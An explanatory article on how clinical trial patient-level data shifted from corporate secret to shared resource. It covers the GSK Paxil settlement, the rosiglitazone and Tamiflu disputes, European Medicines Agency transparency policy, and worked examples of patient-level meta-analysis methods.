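# How clinical trial patient-level data moved from trade secret to shared resource

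## What patient-level trial data are and why companies kept them secret

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by giving it to one group and a placebo or the standard treatment to another, called the control arm. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution that runs it, keeps a record of each participant's age, weight, dose, blood results, symptoms and side effects. These records, one per person and without names, are called patient-level data or individual participant data.

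Until about 2010, drug companies and the agencies that approve drugs treated patient-level trial records as confidential, along with most of the long company reports on each trial. In January 2014 these records were still largely unavailable to outside researchers and the public, according to the *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014) from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. By October 2026 Vivli, a non-profit platform where outside researchers can apply for trial data, listed 8,711 studies. A trial produces several kinds of records, and companies guarded some far more closely than others.

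### One trial, six layers

In a hypothetical trial of a new tablet for arthritis pain, investigators enrol 600 patients at 30 hospitals and randomly assign 300 to the tablet and 300 to a placebo. Each patient comes for eight visits. The investigators count a patient as a responder if pain falls by at least 30% by week 12.

In a trial of 600 patients with eight visits each, hospital staff fill in a case report form at every visit. At 100 pages per patient, the forms total 60,000 pages. Data managers then code the entries, correct errors and add calculated items, such as an age worked out from a birth date. After locking the file, they merge in the codes that show which treatment each patient received. With 40 items per visit, the finished dataset holds 192,000 values. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) points out that analysts never use a very large part of such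 a dataset.

The company's statisticians use the dataset to produce the clinical study report, a standardised document for drug regulators that consists mostly of summary tables. The review *Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib* found about five pages of information per patient in company reports and summaries on that painkiller. At that rate, the arthritis trial would fill some 3,000 pages. The report comes with a short synopsis. The company also enters the main results in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and the investigators write a journal article. The article's headline result is that 165 of 300 patients (55%) responded on the tablet and 120 of 300 (40%) on placebo, a difference of 15 percentage points.

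Suppose patients on the tablet described dizziness in three different ways, and the registry entry and the article list only side effects that affected more than 5% of a group (more than 15 of 300 patients).

| Layer | Size in the invented trial | Dizziness among the 300 on the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | 60,000 pages | Each complaint, as staff wrote it down |
| Dataset | 192,000 values | 27 patients with at least one such complaint |
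| Clinical study report, summary tables | most of 3,000 pages | Dizziness 12, light-headedness 11, unsteadiness 9 |
| Synopsis | 5 pages | A total for all side effects together |
| Registry entry | 30 pages | No entry |
| Journal article | 11 pages | No entry |

Someone who reads only the article has no reason to ask how many patients complained. The summary tables don't show whether the same people complained twice, so the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 32. Someone with the patient-level data can count 27 patients (9%), compared with, say, 10 (3.3%) on placebo.

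Summary tables also may not show which patients the drug helps. Suppose 200 of the 600 patients have poor kidney function, half of them in each group. Among these, 42 of 100 respond on the tablet and 40 of 100 on placebo. Among everyone else, 123 of 200 respond on the tablet and 80 of 200 on placebo. The published gain of 15 points averages a gain of 2 points in patients with poor kidney function and 21.5 points in the rest. If the company broke its results down only by age and sex, nobody can recover this difference from the summary tables.

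Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney (2022), in *Sharing individual participant data*, add that the data can be used to check that the randomisation was sound and to recode outcomes so that several trials measure the same thing in the same way. An outsider needs more than the dataset for most of this work. The Institute of Medicine counts the trial protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the analysts' computer code as part of a full data package. Some questions can be answered only from the original patient records, such as whether a coder mistakenly entered just "fall" for a patient who felt the room spin and then fell on the stairs.

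Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, compared 101 full study reports with the articles and registry reports on the same trials. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, while the articles and registry reports combined did so for 39%. For deaths, the figures were 100% and 53%. Fifteen of the trials had no article or registry report.

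More detail does not always change the answer, though. In *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson (2020) compared study reports, registry entries and articles, which had median lengths of 1,351, 32 and 11 pages. The articles contained 31% of the data points on harms found in the study reports. Yet the pooled estimates from each type of document did not differ significantly, at least where the public sources had enough data for a comparison.

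Both teams compared one kind of summary with another. Companies could release study reports and still withhold patient-level data. Researchers comparing documents on the slimming drug orlistat for *Reporting of harms outcomes* obtained study reports for five trials from the manufacturer, Roche, but all five lacked the two modules that contained individual patient listings.

### What the companies feared

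The dispute involves two legal terms, "trade secret" and "commercially confidential information". A trade secret is information that has value because rivals lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect. Commercially confidential information is a vaguer category used by regulators. EU legislation does not define it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019) observed, so the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, uses its own definitions. One covers non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the owner's "economic interest or competitive position". The publication policy in European Medicines Agency (2019) requires a threat to a "legitimate economic interest", and the word "legitimate" leaves the agency to decide which losses count.

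Precompetitive knowledge is the opposite of both. Rival companies are willing to share it because they do not compete on it. The same dataset contains results that might qualify, such as how far arthritis pain falls on placebo in 12 weeks, and results that would not, such as how far it falls on the new tablet.

Companies' main worry, set out in the drug industry's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* of July 2013, was that competitors could "free ride" on data that others had paid for and use them to win approval of a competing medicine. A rival with a similar tablet could study the arthritis trial's dataset, see that patients with poor kidneys gain almost nothing, and leave them out of its own trial. This would raise the expected gain from 15 points to 21.5. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the rival would need about 80 patients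 per group instead of about 170.

The European Medicines Agency counts this effect as a benefit, since all developers could then learn from past successes and failures. The disagreement is about whether companies would still pay for trials if the lessons went to everyone. In its document, the industry estimated that a new medicine costs $1.2 billion on average and that two medicines in ten earn back what companies spent on them. Those figures show that drug development is expensive and risky, but they don't measure how much of the return depends on keeping trial data secret.

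Another company could also simply submit published trial data as its own evidence for a generic version of the drug, in a country whose regulator would accept it. The Institute of Medicine took this risk seriously and considered such use unfair.

Companies also worried that outsiders would re-analyse the data and report false findings. If a drug works equally well in 20 unrelated subgroups, anyone who tests them all has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). The kidney result above, with a p-value of about 0.02, would be significant at that level and might still be a fluke. A careless analyst could publish it without mentioning the other 19 tests, and a hostile one could do so on purpose. The worry is statistically sound, but it also applies to a sponsor's own analysts, and outsiders can catch them only if they have the data.

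The last reason was privacy. Anonymisation means removing or altering details until nobody can reasonably connect a record with a person. Removing names is rarely enough. If a hospital has only twenty patients in a trial, a neighbour might recognise the 78-year-old woman who broke a hip in March. According to the industry's document, trials in rare diseases may have 25 patients or fewer. Stronger anonymisation limits what reviewers can check. Rydzewska and colleagues explain that without dates, a reviewer can no longer check the randomisation thoroughly or test whether the timing of events is consistent.

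Regulators long sided with the companies. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency refused researchers the study reports on two anti-obesity drugs, citing commercial interests. It later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, that the documents on one of the drugs filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each, and that vetting them for partial release would take disproportionate effort.

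### Why patents and data exclusivity seemed too little

New drugs already had legal protection. A patent bars others from selling the molecule for a fixed term. Under regulatory data exclusivity, for a set number of years the regulator does not let a maker of copies rely on the original company's trials, even if no patent applies. Once that period ends, the maker only has to show that its copy is equivalent to the original.

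Companies saw gaps in both patents and data exclusivity. They usually file the patent before the trials begin, and because research and development takes 10 to 15 years by the industry's own count, much of the patent term has passed by launch. Neither right stops a rival with a different molecule from learning what the trial found. Data exclusivity also applies only in countries that recognise it.

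International law gave companies partial support for keeping data secret. Article 39(3) of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, obliges members to protect "undisclosed" test data that companies must submit for approval. A company could reasonably fear that data posted on a public website would no longer count as undisclosed. However, the same article permits disclosure where it is necessary to protect the public or where the authorities take steps against unfair commercial use. One such step was to bind users by contract. The European Medicines Agency now forbids users of the reports it publishes to cite them in support of a marketing application. It prints a watermark on the reports as a reminder, but accepts no responsibility for whether users comply.

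### Three meanings of "shared"

People on all sides say that trial data are now "shared", and they mean different things by it.

Sharing with the public means that anyone can read the material. Proactive publication means that a regulator releases documents to everyone without waiting for a request. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication*, the agency has done this since October 2016, with personal details and some commercial passages blacked out. It publishes study reports and other summaries, with a few appendices, but not patient-level datasets.

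Approved outside researchers usually get trial data through managed access. Applicants submit a research plan for review and, if approved, sign a data use agreement, a contract that limits what they may do. Some can then download the data, while others must work inside a secure computer system from which they cannot remove the patient records, which Rydzewska and colleagues call a "locked box". Most patient-level sharing on platforms such as Vivli is through managed access. It is used for secondary analysis, in which people who did not run the trial check its result or answer a new question.

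The industry's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* stated that companies were not committing themselves to give patient-level data to competitors, and allowed them to refuse a request if they believed it had a competitive purpose.

A company can therefore share thousands of datasets with academics without giving its competitors anything. If it publishes documents on a public website, competitors can read them too, so companies had good reason to resist publication more than managed access, even where the published documents contained less information.

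### The sequence of events, and three explanations

- June 2007: Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre ask the European Medicines Agency for study reports on two anti-obesity drugs; it refuses in August.
- August 2010: The agency accepts the European Ombudsman's recommendation and agrees to release them.
- December 2010: The agency's policy on requests for documents takes effect.
- July 2013: The drug industry announces its data-sharing principles, to apply from January 2014.
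- October 2014: The agency adopts Policy 0070, on publishing clinical data without a request.
- January 2015: The Institute of Medicine calls for release of the data behind a published trial within six months of the article.
- October 2016: The agency begins publishing study reports online.
- 2018: Vivli opens.
- September 2023: The agency resumes publication for new active substances, after a suspension that spared only COVID-19 medicines.

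There are three competing explanations for this sequence. The first is that researchers, the Ombudsman and regulators demanded the data until companies and agencies gave way. If that is right, access should open after demands, and open furthest where someone had the power to compel it. The second is that sponsors and researchers came to see that pooled patient-level data answer questions no single trial can. In that case, companies should share without compulsion, even with one another. The third is that industry made a limited concession, offering managed access to approved researchers to keep control of the data and prevent their publication. If so, company offers should arrive just before stricter rules and leave the company a veto.

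## The case that outside pressure opened the data

Most of the people who argue that outside pressure opened the data applied that pressure themselves. Peter Gøtzsche worked at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen. Tom Jefferson and Peter Doshi reviewed influenza drugs for Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence. Ben Goldacre, a British doctor, wrote the book *Bad Pharma*, and Fiona Godlee edited the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They say companies faced almost no consequences for keeping trial results secret until a prosecutor, an ombudsman or a journal imposed some. In their account, companies then released what they had to, and outsiders used each release to make the next demand.

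### A fraud suit and a public register

In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant it sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. He accused GSK of "repeated and persistent fraud" and alleged that it had suppressed data from at least four trials in adolescents (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). His evidence included a leaked company memo indicating that GSK had held back negative results in depressed children. Outside researchers later re-analysed one paroxetine trial in adolescents, Study 329.

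Spitzer relied on a New York law against deception and concealment. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*, called it novel to use consumer protection law against a major drug company. Spitzer argued that a company could not promote a drug as remarkably safe and effective while withholding trials that suggested otherwise. He therefore had to show only that GSK's marketing contradicted its unpublished results, not that the company had a general duty to publish.

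GSK settled in August for $2.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size, but the other terms mattered more. *New standard of disclosure set* (Kondro, 2004) reports that GSK had to maintain an online register for ten years, with summaries of all the trials it had sponsored since 27 December 2000. The summaries had to cover side effects, mid-trial changes of method and early terminations, and GSK had to post results within ten months of a drug's launch. The consent order also covered earlier trials if they were "likely to be material to a physician's medical judgment", as Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* reported, and gave GSK until the end of 2005 to post the backlog.

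GSK gave a different account. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already disclosed the negative results through posters, medical letters and meetings, had announced its register in June, and was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. But the suit was also filed in June, and the memo had leaked before then, so the timing doesn't rule out outside pressure, though it leaves open how much of the register GSK would have built without a court order.

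Three years later Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, used the register to examine another GSK product, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). Regulators had approved it because it lowers blood sugar, but nobody had established its effect on the heart. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials covering 27,843 patients. Nissen and Wolski found 35 of the trials through GSK's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal.

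The trials recorded 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 patients in the comparison groups. Simply added up, the rate is slightly lower on the drug (0.55% against 0.59%). But the trials differed in length, in how ill their patients were and in how they divided patients between groups, so the raw totals mislead. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which compares patients only within their own trial. For each trial, it takes the number of heart attacks on the drug, O, and subtracts E, the number that group would have had if heart attacks had struck both groups in proportion to their size. If V is the variance of O in each trial, the pooled odds ratio is

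exp(Σ(O − E) / ΣV).

The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), so the odds were 43% higher on rosiglitazone. For death from cardiovascular causes the ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74), just short of the usual threshold of significance. There were 86 heart attacks on the drug, about 13 more than the 73 or so that the published interval implies would have occurred if it had no effect on the heart. Nissen and Wolski warned that small changes in how events were classified could affect the finding, and reclassifying a few could have made it non-significant.

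They also complained that the summaries did not date each event or show whether a patient who died had also had a heart attack. Without the dates, they could not use the more powerful methods that analyse time to a heart attack. They asked GSK to give the patient-level data to an outside academic centre.

Nissen called the register "a treasure trove" in the *New York Times*, according to the blog KevinMD (2007), while GSK's chief medical officer said the company had known that publishing data could bring trouble. The European Medicines Agency suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, and GSK faced between 10,000 and 20,000 legal cases in the United States, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012). A 2020 re-analysis, this time using patient-level data, again linked the drug to cardiovascular risk, especially heart failure, AJMC reported.

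The legal pressure on GSK is well documented. Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out that the New York settlement legally required GSK to post the results, and without the register Nissen and Wolski would have missed most of the trials they analysed. GSK's experience also shows why other companies might have kept their results to themselves.

### Fifteen trials of two slimming drugs

A few weeks after the rosiglitazone paper, Gøtzsche and his doctoral student Anders Jørgensen asked the European Medicines Agency for the study reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials, seven of orlistat and eight of rimonabant. The published trials showed only a small effect on weight, and data on weight loss were missing for many participants. The two researchers wanted to find out how much the missing data affected the results, and whether the articles had left out outcomes specified in the protocols.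 *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency* (Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, 2011) puts their own delays over the following years at 130 days and their waits for replies at 1,028 days.

The agency twice refused to release the documents in 2007, citing commercial interests, and added further reasons as the dispute went on. It said that it saw no overriding public interest in release, and that evaluating medicines was its job, not the public's. It also argued that removing personal details would take too much work and would leave the documents worthless to the researchers.

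Gøtzsche and Jørgensen complained to the European Ombudsman, Nikiforos Diamandouros, who could recommend release but not order it. In January 2009 he suggested that the agency might let the researchers study the documents privately. The agency rejected the proposal. It had already told him that its rules did not provide for confidentiality agreements or for treating applicants differently according to their motives. By then rimonabant was no longer on the market. The agency had recommended its suspension, and its authorisation ended that same month, yet the agency kept defending the secrecy of the drug's trials for another year and a half.

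In October 2009 the Ombudsman's staff inspected the files and found that the seven orlistat studies filled 33 volumes. The rimonabant studies were much longer, at an estimated 4,000 to 26,000 pages each, so the agency's complaint about workload had some basis. Still, the Danish Medicines Agency had managed to release 56 study reports on a third slimming drug, sibutramine, which came to 14,309 pages without the appendices.

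The Ombudsman's reasoning began with commercial interests, because the question of an overriding public interest would arise only if disclosure did commercial harm. EU courts interpret exceptions to public access narrowly. An agency must show that release would "specifically and actually" undermine the interest it wants to protect, and the risk must be foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The European Ombudsman went through the three kinds of confidential information that the agency had listed:

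- **Research not yet patented.** The companies had submitted the reports to get marketing approval, not a patent, and both drugs already had patents.
- **Formulae and manufacturing methods.** The reports contained none.
- **Information with no commercial value of its own whose release could still do damage, such as development plans.** The agency had insisted that the reports did have commercial value, so they could not belong here by its own definition. They contained no such plans either.

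The agency had also claimed that rivals could use the reports to develop the same or a similar drug. The Ombudsman found this hard to believe, since the reports describe what a drug does to people, not what it consists of. He also doubted that rivals could learn more about a company's long-term strategy from the reports than from the agency's own published assessments.

This is a good answer to the fear that someone will copy the molecule, but a weaker one to the concern about the rival in the arthritis example, who already has a molecule and wants to know which patients to leave out of the next trial. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen argued that unpublished results tend to be worse than published ones and would therefore put competitors off. But results that save a rival from an expensive failure are also worth money to it. The Ombudsman also noted that there was no sign the agency had asked the two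 manufacturers for their views. He was judging a regulator's guess about commercial harm, and companies with evidence of their own might have made a better case.

The European Ombudsman (2010) sent his recommendation to the agency in May 2010 and announced publicly on 7 June that the refusal was maladministration. The agency reversed its refusal on 31 August. It cited recent EU case law, while Gøtzsche and Jørgensen credit the Ombudsman's press release. The timing favours their explanation, because the judgment dated from January and the agency did not change course until the finding was public. However, a slow legal review could also explain the delay.

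The documents arrived on 1 February 2011. Some included anonymised patient-level data, which the researchers had told the Ombudsman they were not asking for.

The case also changed the agency's general policy. In late 2010 the agency announced new access rules that applied the Ombudsman's recommendations from two disputes more widely, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy* (2010). The disputes were the slimming-drug case and one in which an Irish citizen had asked for reports of suspected side effects of an acne drug. Within months, researchers who had been trying to get data from Roche, the Swiss company that also made orlistat, were taking advantage of the agency's new openness.

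### Tamiflu

From the mid-2000s, governments spent billions of pounds stockpiling two influenza drugs, Roche's oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and GSK's zanamivir (Relenza), in case of a pandemic. Much of the case for oseltamivir rested on a 2003 analysis of ten trials, which reported that the drug cut hospital admissions in adults by 59% and chest infections that needed antibiotics by 55%. Roche had sponsored all ten trials, funded the analysis and employed some of its authors. In 2009, while the Cochrane team was updating its own review, a reader pointed out that only two of the ten trials had been published.

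Jefferson asked the authors of the analysis for the data. They did not have them and referred him to Roche. Roche offered access under a contract that would have kept the data confidential, along with the existence of the contract itself, and the reviewers would not sign. On 8 December 2009 the company publicly promised to make full study reports available to physicians and scientists "within the coming days". Jefferson and Doshi (2014), in *Multisystem failure*, list what came and when:

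| Date | Supplier | What the reviewers received |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Roche | 3,195 pages on the ten trials; no report complete |
| 2011 | European Medicines Agency | Over 20,000 pages from 16 oseltamivir reports; all but one incomplete |
| 2013 | GSK | Full reports of 30 zanamivir trials |
| 2013 | Roche | 77 full reports of oseltamivir trials |

Before Roche delivered the reports it had promised, it gave a series of reasons for withholding them, which Doshi and colleagues quote with their dates. In October 2009, before the promise, it said that another group was starting a similar analysis. In August 2010 it questioned the reviewers' independence and objected that they copied journalists into their emails. By January 2011 it was saying that they had all the data they needed, and in April it added that assessing medicines was a job for regulators. Roche also asked for the reviewers'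 analysis plan, which they considered a reasonable request. They sent the plan in December 2010, but Roche still did not release the reports. Doshi and his co-authors were a party to the dispute, but readers could check much of their account because the *BMJ* later put the correspondence online.

The European Medicines Agency's files were incomplete, so no access policy could have given the reviewers everything they needed. Roche had never given the agency the full study reports for at least 15 oseltamivir trials, apparently because the agency had not asked for them. The reviewers had to get the rest from Roche, and they had no legal means of forcing the company to provide it.

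In October 2012 the *BMJ* launched a website for the emails and letters as part of an open data campaign. Godlee wrote an open letter to a member of Roche's board, and she and 27 others signed a letter to *The Times* calling on drug companies to release trial data on all medicines in current use (Medical Xpress, 2012). In April 2013 Roche offered the reports of all 74 trials it said it had sponsored, edited to protect patients and "legitimate commercial interests" (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). Goldacre and Cochrane doubted that this was everything (PharmaTimes, *Roche succumbs to pressure over Tamiflu data*). Roche eventually released 77 reports, which Jefferson and Doshi believe is close to the full set, and put no limits on their use. GSK, which had also wanted a contract, suddenly dropped that requirement.

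*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the review that followed, drew on 107 study reports and formally analysed 46 trials with more than 24,000 participants. In adults with flu symptoms, oseltamivir shortened the time to relief by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It reduced reported pneumonia by one case for every 100 people treated, but those diagnoses were unverified, and the effect was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia. One extra person in 22 vomited, and one extra in 28 felt nauseous. When taken as a preventive, the drug spared one person in 33 from flu with symptoms and caused a psychiatric side effect in one in 94.

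The trials did not solidly support the main reason for stockpiling oseltamivir to treat the sick, which was that it would reduce serious complications. The full reports also showed that more analysis of the same trials would not settle the matter, because no oseltamivir study report defined pneumonia or any other complication, and half the trial protocols did not list complications as an outcome.

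The US Food and Drug Administration, which had seen the full reports, had reached a similar view long before and required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections. Other agencies, which had only partial reports or none, told doctors the opposite. Because the full reports were secret, outsiders could not find out which agencies were right.

Not everyone accepted the conclusions. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* contrasts the Cochrane review, which counted everyone treated, with a later Roche-funded analysis that found the benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed infection. If the drug works only against influenza, including people with other infections dilutes its measured effect. But doctors often have to prescribe it before they know what a patient has. CEBM noted that the US Centers for Disease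 Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drugs. The World Health Organization moved oseltamivir from its core list of essential medicines to the complementary list in 2017 because of doubts about its efficacy, according to *Modeling viral shedding and symptom outcomes in oseltamivir-treated experimental influenza infection*.

The sequence of events is strong but not conclusive evidence that public pressure made Roche release the reports. Roche did not release them during three years of private requests, then did so within a year of the public campaign. But other things changed in the same period, including GSK's policy and the European regulator's plans to publish reports itself.

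### A fine, a publishing rule and a leaked plan

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle American claims about how it had marketed and priced its drugs. The Alaska Department of Law's *GlaxoSmithKline to Pay $3 Billion to Settle Drug Marketing and Pricing Claims* (2012) called the agreement the largest healthcare fraud settlement in US history. That October GSK announced that it would give outside researchers access to patient-level data. Applicants would need a reasonable scientific question and a research protocol, and would have to promise to publish their findings, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*.

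GSK made its offer a few months after the settlement, when its damaged reputation gave it good reason to show that it had changed. Those who favour the pressure explanation see this timing as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the settlement prompted the offer, and GSK gave scientific reasons for it. GSK had also kept a public register since 2004, which may have made sharing patient-level data less frightening than it was for a company that had published little.

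Godlee said GSK's move highlighted the "rank absurdity" of a system in which companies did not routinely release all trial data once regulators had made their decisions. From January 2013, the *BMJ* accepted trials of drugs and devices only if the authors promised to make anonymised patient-level data available on reasonable request. A journal cannot fine companies, but they want their trials in prominent journals because doctors read them and sales representatives hand out copies of the articles. The policy's weakness is that a company could submit its article to another journal.

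AllTrials, a campaign whose founders included the *BMJ*, Goldacre and the charity Sense about Science, began the same month. It called on companies to register every trial and report the results, including those from old trials of drugs that doctors already prescribed. Its supporters often cited an estimate, repeated in BBC News' *Roche agrees to release all trial data on Tamiflu drug*, that half of all clinical trials have never been published. By mid-2013 the European Medicines Agency had drafted a policy to publish far more trial data itself.

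The drug industry's two main associations, PhRMA in the United States and EFPIA in Europe, opposed the draft. In July 2013, leaked documents revealed a plan to get patient groups to lobby against it, according to Gaffney (2013), in *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency*. Patient groups could have raised fears about privacy without appearing to defend profits. The leak brought a lot of bad press. Within days, in what Gaffney called "an abrupt about-face", the associations published their data-sharing principles.

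The leak may have embarrassed the associations into announcing the principles sooner, but it is unlikely to have produced them. PhRMA's president, John Castellani, said that every member company of both associations had committed to the principles, and dozens of companies do not agree on a policy in a few days. The associations must have begun work on the text before the leak, probably with the agency's draft in mind.

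The principles also gave the campaigners less than they wanted. AllTrials complained that the principles left out older trials, which provided the evidence for drugs patients were already taking. Castellani replied that participants in those trials might not have consented to wider use of their data, and that many approved drugs were already being studied further. When asked whether the associations would support a law making the principles compulsory, he said it would be "unnecessary".

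### Critics wanted reports, and companies offered patient data

Most of the pressure was for summaries and study reports. Spitzer obtained summaries, the Ombudsman's case and the long dispute with Roche concerned reports and protocols, and AllTrials campaigned for results. Yet GSK offered access to patient-level data in October 2012, and the two associations did so in July 2013, though no court or ombudsman had told them to. AbbVie and InterMune went to court to stop the European Medicines Agency from handing over their study reports. If companies released only what outsiders forced them to, they should have guarded patient-level data, the most detailed records, most closely.

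Supporters of the pressure explanation can reply that critics had asked for patient-level data too. Nissen and Wolski did so in 2007, and the Cochrane team's first request to Roche, in 2009, was for the raw data from the ten trials. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen wanted regulators to collect such data from companies and publish them. Campaigners did not always distinguish patient-level data from clinical study reports. In *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*, Godlee (2012) asked the Roche board member for "the raw data" so that Cochrane could complete a review "based on clinical study reports". Companies that heard a general demand for openness had some choice in how to meet it.

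That reply explains why companies had to offer something, but not why they chose to offer patient-level data to approved applicants under contract. The *BMJ*'s rule comes closest to a demand for that arrangement, but it took effect after GSK's announcement. In 2009, the Ombudsman had already suggested private access for a named research team to the European Medicines Agency, and Roche had offered the Cochrane reviewers a version of it. The agency refused the suggestion, and the reviewers refused Roche's offer because they wanted to show everyone the evidence behind their conclusions.

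## The case that better science made sharing worth it

Patient-level data can answer questions that a study report cannot, so companies have their own reason to share them. Hans-Georg Eichler, the senior medical officer of the European Medicines Agency, and three colleagues made this argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2013, calling access to such data "a boon to drug developers". They replied to the industry's complaint about free riding that it "may ultimately pay dividends for innovative companies". They ended by calling it ironic that the organisations most opposed to wider access stood to gain so much from it, a passage that The Hospitalist reprinted in *Experts call for broad sharing of clinical trial data*.

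Trials were getting slower and more expensive, many drugs failed, and health systems increasingly paid for a drug only for patients likely to benefit. According to PharmaTimes' *Data-sharing will benefit drug development, say EMA officials* (2013), Eichler's group thought that patient records from past trials could help with all of this. A company could learn which traits predict how patients fare regardless of treatment, and balance those traits between the groups in its next trial. It could also recruit the patients most likely to respond, as the rival in the arthritis example does by leaving out people with poor kidney function. If no trial had compared two drugs directly, the company could compare them through their placebo-controlled trials, using patient-level data to adjust for differences between the patients. It could also avoid repeating a trial that had already failed elsewhere.

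Pooled patient records had already helped researchers validate surrogate endpoints for HIV and colorectal cancer drugs. These are early measurements that reliably predict a later outcome such as death, so trials that use them can finish sooner. There was less evidence that sharing data would prevent wasted trials. Techdirt's *Why Opening Up Clinical Trials Data Is Good For Pharma Companies Too* (2013) quoted Eichler's group as referring to "at least one documented case" in which data from completed trials could have spared participants a possible risk and saved millions of dollars. The group was defending its own agency's draft policy, and most of what it described was a prediction.

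Two GSK executives made a similar case from inside the industry. Nisen and Rockhold (2013), in *Access to Patient-Level Data from GlaxoSmithKline Clinical Trials*, called sharing "the right thing to do, both scientifically and for society". Perry Nisen (not Steven Nissen, who wrote the rosiglitazone paper) gave more practical reasons in an interview with Koberstein (2013), in *Do The Right Thing*. He pointed out that nobody will repeat a trial of 38,000 people to answer a new question. He also said that GSK's own scientists struggled to combine the company's trials because the data sat in separate databases and followed different standards, that they had no full view of what other companies had found, and that outsiders analyzing GSK's drugs did worse work because they lacked the data.

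GSK was also concerned about its reputation. The Pink Sheet's *Glaxo Opens Its Clinical Trial Library To Encourage Drug Development* (2012) described the company's aims as promoting drug discovery and showing that it "hides no secrets". Nisen cited the chief executive's wish to build trust. GSK's statements therefore can't show which motive mattered more.

### Combining patients from different trials

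A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials. Most use published averages, but a patient-level meta-analysis goes back to the individual records. Clarke, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *Individual patient data meta-analysis in cancer*, describe how this works:

1. A small central team asks the investigators of every relevant trial for a few details on each patient, such as age, assigned treatment and date of death.
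2. The team applies the same definitions to all the trials. In childhood leukaemia, for example, some American trials counted patients up to 21 as children, while British trials often stopped at 14.
3. The team checks the records and asks the investigators about anything odd. If a trial closed one of its treatments early, only patients who joined while both were open belong in the comparison.
4. Statisticians analyse each trial separately, so that they compare patients only with others in the same trial.
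5. They combine the trials' results and give more weight to the more precise ones.

The method is especially useful for finding out whether a drug works better in some patients than in others. A single trial is rarely large enough to show this, because detecting such a difference typically takes at least four times as many patients as detecting the drug's overall effect, according to Riley, Debray and colleagues (2020) in *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*.

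Suppose a company has run three trials of one drug, each with 200 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo. In every trial, 40% of patients on placebo respond, whatever their age. The trials with more older patients also used a higher dose.

| Trial | Dose | Aged 65 or over | Gain over placebo, all patients | Responders under 65, drug and placebo | Responders 65 or over, drug and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
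| A | 10 mg | 20% | 10 points | 80 of 160, 64 of 160 | 20 of 40, 16 of 40 |
| B | 20 mg | 50% | 15 points | 55 of 100, 40 of 100 | 55 of 100, 40 of 100 |
| C | 40 mg | 80% | 20 points | 24 of 40, 16 of 40 | 96 of 160, 64 of 160 |

Within each trial, younger and older patients gain the same amount: 10 points in trial A, 15 in B and 20 in C. The higher dose produced the larger gains. But someone who has only the averages sees the gain double as the share of older patients rises from 20% to 80%. A straight line through the three trials predicts about 7 points for patients under 65 and 23 for those over 65, so doctors might stop giving the drug to younger people.

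To test this properly, a statistician takes the gain in older patients minus the gain in younger patients for each trial. If d is that difference and v its variance, the pooled estimate is

Σ(d / v) / Σ(1 / v).

In this example every d is zero, so the pooled estimate is zero too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to +13 points. This rules out the gap of nearly 17 points that the averages suggested, but even with 1,200 patients it doesn't rule out a smaller gap.

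A statistician who has the records can still get the wrong answer. If the statistician puts the younger patients from all three trials into one group and the older patients into another, 159 of 300 younger patients (53%) and 171 of 300 older patients (57%) respond on the drug, compared with 40% of each age group on placebo. The older patients seem to gain 4 percentage points more from the drug than the younger ones, because most of the older patients came from the high-dose trial.

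In *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* (2017), Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues call comparing trial averages "daft", comparing patients within trials "deft", and mixing the two "deluded". Of 82 patient-level meta-analyses from 2011 to 2014, they found two that were clearly deft and 19 that were deluded. Another 54 didn't describe their method well enough to tell. *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects* (2025) reports that many analysts still mix the two.

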